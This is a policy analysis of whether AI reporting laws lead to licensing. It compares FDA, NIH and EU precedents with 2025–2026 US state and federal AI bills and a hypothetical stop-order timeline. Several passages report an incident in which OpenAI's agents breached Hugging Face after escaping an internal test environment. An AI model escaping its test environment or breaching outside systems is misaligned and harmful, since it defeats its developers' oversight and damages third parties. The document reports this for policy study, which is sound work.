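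A decade after the audit, *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020) found that the agency had dealt with only a few of the criticisms. In August 2026, the FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026) proposed making the notices compulsory, with comments due by 9 December. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had made ending unreported decisions a priority. Under the proposal, companies could still sell an ingredient while the agency reviewed the notice. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), the FDA does not claim that failing to notify would make a food illegal; the failure would only help the agency decide which products to check first.

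Courts may strike down even this modest duty to notify. Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations* (2026) reports that in 2016 the FDA said it had no express statutory authority to require notices. Congress has since considered bills to grant that authority but has passed none. The FDA now relies on powers it says existing law implies, and judges no longer defer to agencies on such questions.

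The FDA's main legal argument for compulsory notices is that they would reveal ingredients that companies call GRAS but that legally need approval as additives. The notices would therefore help officials find cases for a licensing system that has existed since 1958. American AI laws have no licensing system behind them, so an official who finds a worrying report has no similar process to refer it to.

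### Recombinant DNA research

The alarm over genetic research that led to Britain's advisory group also led to American rules. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, issued guidelines on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and allowed others only in laboratories with specified safeguards, which the institution had to certify to the NIH. Complying was a condition of NIH grants, so private companies could ignore the guidelines.

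In 1977 members of Congress introduced bills that would have brought companies under federal control, some of them through licensing. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none passed. The existing guidelines may have helped defeat them, which would fit the view that light rules displace licensing, but the evidence about the danger was also changing. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that June, specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* bacteria used in most experiments was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into such bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less able to infect the mice than the virus itself.

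The NIH relaxed its guidelines for recombinant DNA research from the end of 1978. Over the next few years it exempted many experiments, reduced the safeguards for others and passed most approvals to biosafety committees at the scientists' own institutions. In 1982 its advisory committee rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary.

Every institution that receives NIH money for such research must still comply, as University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) explains. The guidelines now sort experiments into six tiers:

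| Section | Example | Permission needed before work begins |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | Giving a microbe resistance to a medically important drug, if it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally | The NIH director and the local committee |
| III-B | Cloning the genes for extremely potent toxins | An NIH office and the local committee |
| III-C | Transferring genes into human volunteers | The local committee, as well as the separate approvals for human trials |
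| III-D | Growing more than 10 litres of culture; work with some engineered influenza viruses | The local committee |
| III-E | Work with no more than two-thirds of the genome of a virus that infects animals or plants | None; the scientist notifies the local committee when the work starts |
| III-F | Exempt experiments, such as many routine ones with laboratory *E. coli* | None |

The examples for III-D and III-E come from a summary by Middle Tennessee State University (2026). Under III-E, a scientist files a description of the experiment with the committee on the day she starts. The members, colleagues who know the laboratory, review it afterwards and can require changes, so III-E combines information-only notification with something close to a stop order. It suits experiments in which a few weeks of unreviewed work can do little harm.

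The NIH has continued to move work between tiers. A February 1998 notice added to III-E the breeding of genetically altered rodents that need only the lowest level of containment (NIH, 1998). In 2018 the NIH proposed ending its advisory committee's review of human gene-transfer trials and the requirement to report them to the NIH, and it ended both in 2019. The FDA can still put such a trial on hold, so the change removed a second federal review of the same work.

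This is the clearest case of justified relaxation, because people tested the danger directly and kept approval for the experiments that still worried them. Institutions' filings helped the NIH see who was doing what, but the decisive evidence came from the mouse experiments and the assessment of the bacterium. Self-interest played a part, since many of the scientists who judged the risk also wanted fewer restrictions, and the NIH was both funding the research and regulating it. Decades of routine cloning without the feared epidemics suggest the scientists were right about ordinary laboratory work.

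### Telecoms licences in the European Union

Under an EU directive of 1997, governments could still require phone companies to hold individual licences in many cases. The Authorisation Directive of 2002, which took effect in July 2003, replaced most of these licences with a general authorisation, which lets any company that accepts the standing conditions offer a service. A regulator may require a notice but may not make the company wait for a decision. Companies still need individual rights to use some radio frequencies and telephone numbers, and regulators can stop a company that seriously and repeatedly breaks the conditions. Legislators acted mainly to open national markets, because differing procedures kept new companies out. Newcomers stood to gain, while established operators had benefited from the old system. Safety evidence and information from notices played little part, but the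 change hardly eroded safety oversight, since the licences had done more to limit competition than to prevent accidents.

### How much a quiet record proves

Officials who want to relax a rule often point to a lack of reported accidents. The value of that evidence depends on how well the reporting works. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an activity is dangerous, that a dangerous one would cause a serious incident within five years, and that five years pass without a report. If the reporting system would have caught such an incident nine times in ten, the chance that the activity is dangerous falls to:

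(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4 per cent

If the system would have caught it only one time in five, the chance is still:

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) = 16.7 per cent

The FDA's position on food ingredients is closer to the second calculation. California's and New York's AI laws may be too, because developers do not have to report some serious events, such as a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone. A few years without reports of serious incidents under those laws would therefore be weak evidence that frontier models are safe or that licensing is unnecessary.

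### Whether a licence can be undone

Legislators and agencies undid or loosened approval rules in Sweden, in American laboratories and in European telecoms. The NIH took less than three years because it could rewrite its own guidelines, while Sweden's first relaxation took nine years and required an act of parliament. These cases were chosen because the rules changed, so they can't show how often unnecessary licensing requirements survive.

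A licensing law would be easier to relax if it let the agency move activities to a lighter tier once tests show that they are safe, as the NIH does. This would reduce the option value of waiting. In the earlier invented example, licensing at once was worth $4 billion on average, and waiting for perfectly informative notices was worth $20 billion. If officials could withdraw a needless licence after it had cost $5 billion instead of $20 billion, licensing at once would be worth 0.2 × $100 billion − 0.8 × $5 billion, or $16 billion. The advantage of waiting would shrink from $16 billion to $4 billion.

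## Whether information duties have led to approval powers over AI in the United States

As of 1 December 2026, no American law required developers to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model, but officials and legislators had gained or proposed several new powers since the first reporting duties. Their reasons are the most direct evidence on whether notification leads to licensing.

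A new licensing proposal doesn't by itself show that information duties lead to licensing, because such proposals predate the duties. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body for advanced models in September 2023, about seven weeks before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Better evidence would be a legislator using a company's filing under one law to argue for a stricter one, or an agency using the reports it receives to gain control over releases.

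### California, New York and Illinois

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut the models down. It would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though no official would have had to approve models beforehand. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the written safety plans and incident reports but not the ban, the shutdown requirement or the audits.

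The veto of California's stronger bill came a year before the state's notification law, so the law can't have caused the veto, even though it looks like notification took the stronger bill's place. In New York, the governor and legislators also gave up a ban on unreasonably risky releases and kept the reporting duties. In both states, the reporting law was what remained after the stronger rule failed, and it is unclear whether the stronger rule could have become law in any form.

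The next state laws added to California's. New York shortened the deadline for incident reports and created its register. Illinois passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026, and Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models. The audits start in 2028. California has also considered bills on who may check models. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself in a lawsuit. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. Under both bills the state would decide who may check a model, but developers would not need the state's permission to release one.

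These steps fit the prediction that powers grow in stages, but not the prediction that officials' files would drive the growth, because the files barely existed. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, after Governor Hochul had signed the first version of the RAISE Act. She signed the final version on 27 March, before most developers would have finished their first quarterly summary, and the Illinois bill passed about two months later. California's emergency office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 2027. An official may have briefed a legislator in private, but the traceable influence came from the wording of the earlier laws, which later drafters copied, and not from the reports.

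In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objected to copying SB 53 into federal law. It argued that a state can repair a weak law quickly, since legislatures such as California's pass hundreds of substantive bills a year. Amending a federal law can take years even when everyone agrees on the change. A federal copy of SB 53 could therefore lock in a weak standard unless an agency had authority to change which models, developers and incidents it covered. ARI also pointed out that SB 53 contains no emergency power.

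### The order of 2 June and the export controls

The Trump administration opposed most of this at the start of 2026. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration's legislative framework of 20 March asked Congress to override state AI laws and explicitly opposed a new federal body to write rules for AI. In April, Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities, and the White House started drafting an executive order.

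The draft would have given the government access to certain models for up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but officials disagreed about how much oversight to impose and delayed it, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Technology companies and some of the president's advisers, including the investor David Sacks, lobbied against the draft. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, cut the maximum to 30 days and let companies choose whether to participate. Officials would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covered.

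The order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. He added that officials had agreed to apply the scheme only to models with a marked jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to every new version. On this account, the order let a company share a model early, during weeks when it would have been testing the model anyway, and created neither a licence nor a waiting period.

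Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department issued the export control directive that Sexton criticised. It covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls are a form of licensing, since a company needs the government's permission to supply a controlled item to foreigners. The directive forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from the public until officials lifted the restrictions.

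OpenAI had its next model, GPT-5.6, ready that month. It told the government about its plans and the model's capabilities, and on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it was starting with "a limited preview" at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

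### Whether this amounts to de facto licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank in Washington, argues that information duties have led to approval powers. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), he concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but thinks that together they did. He says the government now sets the standards, decides who gets early access and determines when a company may release a model. After what happened to Anthropic, he argues, every other developer knows what might happen if it refuses.

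The GPT-5.6 release meets the term's requirement that a company wait for the government in particular. OpenAI said it held back the full launch because the government had asked it to. The delay lasted thirteen days and ended the day after officials reportedly cleared the launch. Altman's complaint makes it unlikely that OpenAI wanted the delay for other reasons and blamed officials for it.

However, one release is weak evidence for calling it a system. OpenAI could have refused without breaking any law, and it did release the model to some customers. Conner treats the export controls as a punishment for refusing the government's requests, but a flaw in Fable's safeguards reportedly triggered them. He also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. If Sacks is right about the scheme's scope, it would not cover most new models.

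The administration could resolve much of this by publishing its rules. In early August it reportedly completed the framework that the June order called for, but declined to release it. Outsiders can't tell whether companies have a clear right to launch after 30 days or need a signal that officials are satisfied, and several senators have written to ask. Conner worries that a president could use such secrecy to favour a friendly company or hold back a competitor. This objection applies more to informal control than to a statutory licence, which would come with written standards and a right to go to court.

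The episode does not fit a simple version of either hypothesis. Officials did not need a notification law to gain their strongest practical control over releases, which came seventeen months after Trump had abolished the compulsory federal reports. This is what one would expect if approval appears mainly where notification is absent. But voluntary notice mattered, because officials asked for a limited launch after OpenAI had briefed them. The request carried weight because the government had just used a legal power against a competitor. A state office in California could receive the same briefing and have no similar power to back up a request.

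Informal control also created demand for a statute. The week after the export controls, LawAI wrote that the incident showed a need to handle national security risks from AI openly, on a sound legal basis and with democratic legitimacy. Conner wants Congress to authorize a stop order that would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. People who object to officials controlling releases without rules may therefore support a law that gives those officials more explicit power.

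The administration went back to voluntary commitments on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it gives officials no say over releases. On the same day, Senator Ted Cruz blocked Warner's AI Safety Board bill.

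The coincidence would fit the theory that voluntary measures reduce the pressure on legislators, but Cruz did not need them as an excuse to oppose regulation. According to Lennett, he led an attempt in 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would combine the state reporting duties with a stop order. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first published a draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June, which included a three-year bar on state laws. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The two representatives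 introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on frontier models, in July.

Under the bill's registry provision, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file, which is almost word for word New York's rule. Developers would disclose the same kind of details as in New York, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would publish a list of the companies that had filed. The penalty for failing to file would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. As in New York, officials could not reject a truthful statement, so the registry would still be information-only notification.

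The federal register would include some companies that the states' main duties don't cover. The states' threshold is $500 million in annual revenue, while the bill would require developers to register if, over three years, they had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A heavily funded laboratory with modest sales would therefore have to register, but one with almost no sales would not.

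Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the June draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Unlike in California, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count as such an incident even if nobody had been hurt.

The public reports on new models would still be due only by the day of release. But the companies would lose some control over their safety frameworks, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements and review them every year.

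ARI had wanted an agency to be able to adjust a federal law's coverage. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. As smaller models become more capable, lowering the thresholds is the adjustment most likely to matter for safety, and it would need another act of Congress.

A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an independent verification organisation to judge the harder question of whether their precautions were good enough. The bill defines this as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk.

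The Commerce Department would license these organisations. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified was inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give it a strong reason to report doubts. If it did, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response and 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

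The developer could still release the model. The bill would fine it for refusing to hire the auditor, withholding records or missing a deadline, but not for an unfavourable verdict. Only one more rule, barring the sale of any model without a favourable report, would be needed to give the licensed auditors approval power. The bill would therefore put more of a licensing system in place than a register of names and addresses does.

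The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after finding that the danger still existed.

Suppose Larkmoor is one of the biggest developers, and on 1 June its verification organisation concludes that a model it already uses internally poses such a risk. The organisation has until 4 June to tell the Secretary. The rest of the timetable might run like this:

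| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 June | The Secretary serves a provisional order, and Larkmoor must stop using the model |
| 11 June | Larkmoor asks for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order |
| 11 July | Deadline for the Secretary's decision |
| 18 July | The provisional order lapses, a week after the decision, unless a final order replaces it |
| 16 October | A final order issued on 18 July lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

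While an order lasts, it works much like a licence for that one model. Larkmoor may not use the model until it meets the order's conditions or the order ends. But the burden of proof is on the Secretary, and if the Secretary does nothing in October, Larkmoor may start again even if it has changed nothing. A licence would reverse both rules. To issue an order, officials would also have to learn of the danger, and most developers on the register would have no licensed auditor with a duty to tell them.

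The same section would also take power away from the government, because it would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to repeat the June action on that ground would have to follow the bill's procedure, which sets time limits and requires written reasons and reports to Congress. An order based on a different danger, such as a foreign army's access to a model, might still fall outside the rule. The bill would therefore replace some of the existing informal control with a formal power that is easier to challenge.

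The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, independent auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill would preempt. The bill's description of auditing also mentions requirements that a developer obtain certification, registration "or other approval" as a condition of developing or releasing a model. That appears to rule out most state licensing schemes, at least those that rely on outside assessment.

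Unlike the June draft, the July bill sets no end date for this restriction. But the restriction covers fewer subjects, which some critics of the draft welcomed. In a statement archived by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, citing its narrower preemption and its audits.

This is the clearest example so far that both hypotheses can be true of one law. The federal government would gain a corps of licensed auditors and the power to issue stop orders, both of which could help it adopt licensing later. But the states, which have been quicker to add new duties, could no longer adopt licensing first.

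### What prompted each step

The public record gives a reasonably good idea of what set off most of these steps, although several causes usually acted together.

| Step | New power over models | Most visible cause |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | None | The veto of SB 1047 and the expert report that followed it |
| Final RAISE Act, March 2026 | None | Negotiations after the first version, with California's law as the template |
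| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | None in law | Anthropic's own announcement about Mythos |
| Export controls, June 2026 | Temporary withdrawal of two models | Another company's report of a flaw in Fable's safeguards |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | An informal request | OpenAI's voluntary briefing, soon after the export controls |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Stop orders, if it passes | Earlier drafts and state laws, then the breach of Hugging Face |
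| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Shutdown orders, if it passes | The breach of Hugging Face |
| Trahan's revised outline, November 2026 | Corrective orders, if it passes | Probably the midterm elections |

None of the causes is a report that a company filed because a law required it. Companies' own announcements and visible failures appear repeatedly.

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents can't have inspired much of the FRONTIER Act's text, though it could easily get credit for the bill. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, and the bill's official file is timestamped the next morning. The June draft already provided for incident reports and verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

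In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, an announcement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin supported the bill by pointing out that an advanced system had escaped its developer's test environment that week. She said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers, experts and campaign groups with improving the draft. None of the six sponsors who explained their support there mentioned a report filed under California's law, which had by then been in force for almost seven months.

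The other bill that week, the AI Kill Switch Act, followed the breach more closely. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

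The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. It counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing, and a system only if the company offers it to others. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill also applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, which would exclude a brand-new model. The EU's definition of a serious incident has a similar gap, but the US bill came after the breach.

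A notification system with a better definition could have helped the drafters a little, because they would have learned from a full report on the breach which model was involved and where the escape began. This suggests that notification could improve the design of later powers, even if it doesn't lead to them.

The Senate draft on which talks stalled in September went further than either House bill because it would have let the government block unsafe models. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would also have overridden state AI laws. Both bipartisan packages include preemption, which suggests that it is one of the concessions needed to win Republican support for new federal powers. That concession is greater for people who expect the states to act first.

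### After the election

The election on 3 November gave the Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so it does not separate voters who wanted stricter rules for frontier models from those who objected to a data centre near their homes. On the same day, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring.

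Trahan changed her position on state laws within weeks. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised bill that would preempt only weaker state laws, creating "a federal floor". Lau and colleagues add that the new version would widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build their next models with little human involvement. It would also allow corrective orders, which require a developer to fix a problem. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The bill had lost some of its bipartisan support because it had become stricter, which suggests that the July text was close to the limit of what both parties would accept before the election.

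On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another AI safety bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as bipartisan, and Maloy is a Republican from Utah. An outline can mention "oversight" and "testing" without settling what happens if a model fails, so the bill can't be classified until its sponsors write the operative clauses. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure with its own federal floor. He also wants Congress to pass his shutdown bill before the new members arrive in January.

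The proposals closest to approval powers come from the edges of this debate. On 1 October, Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, published a framework, not yet a bill, under which AI companies would need a public charter to operate, as national banks do. Companies worth $1 billion or more would have to get theirs from Congress and renew it every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework would therefore license both companies and products. It is modelled on banking law, and much of it concerns market power, union rights and board seats, so it draws little on the AI reporting laws.

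Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently, which would leave no such systems for a licensing agency to approve.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the most detailed industry proposal on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the proposal would require companies to assess risks before training a model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Amodei also suggested a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

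That waiting period comes between the end of training and internal use, when a notice is otherwise weakest. In the earlier Larkmoor example, officials needed 75 days from the notice, so a 90-day wait from that date would be long enough, but a 60-day wait would not.

Anthropic has an interest in such a rule. It says it has already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks for security, and a law would impose similar delays on competitors that have not volunteered for them. This is a reason to expect competitors to resist the proposal, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Amodei's outline is further evidence that the pressure for approval powers comes from companies' experience with their own models rather than from officials' reading of their reports.

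Under current Senate rules most legislation needs 60 votes to reach a final vote, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans to get any of these bills that far. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. With every member voting and all the Democrats in favour, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump's June order expressly ruled out licensing, so a bill that required permission for every frontier model would probably need enough votes to override a veto. A temporary stop order looks easier to pass, because a Republican helped to write one and the administration has already shown that it wants to be able to restrict a model.

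Committee politics could slow even that. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and respond to incidents.

The states may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Whether those states can go beyond reporting duties depends largely on which of Trahan's two versions Congress chooses. The July text would bar New York from adding an approval requirement to its register, while the November outline would allow it, so a federal notification law based on the outline would leave states free to require licenses.
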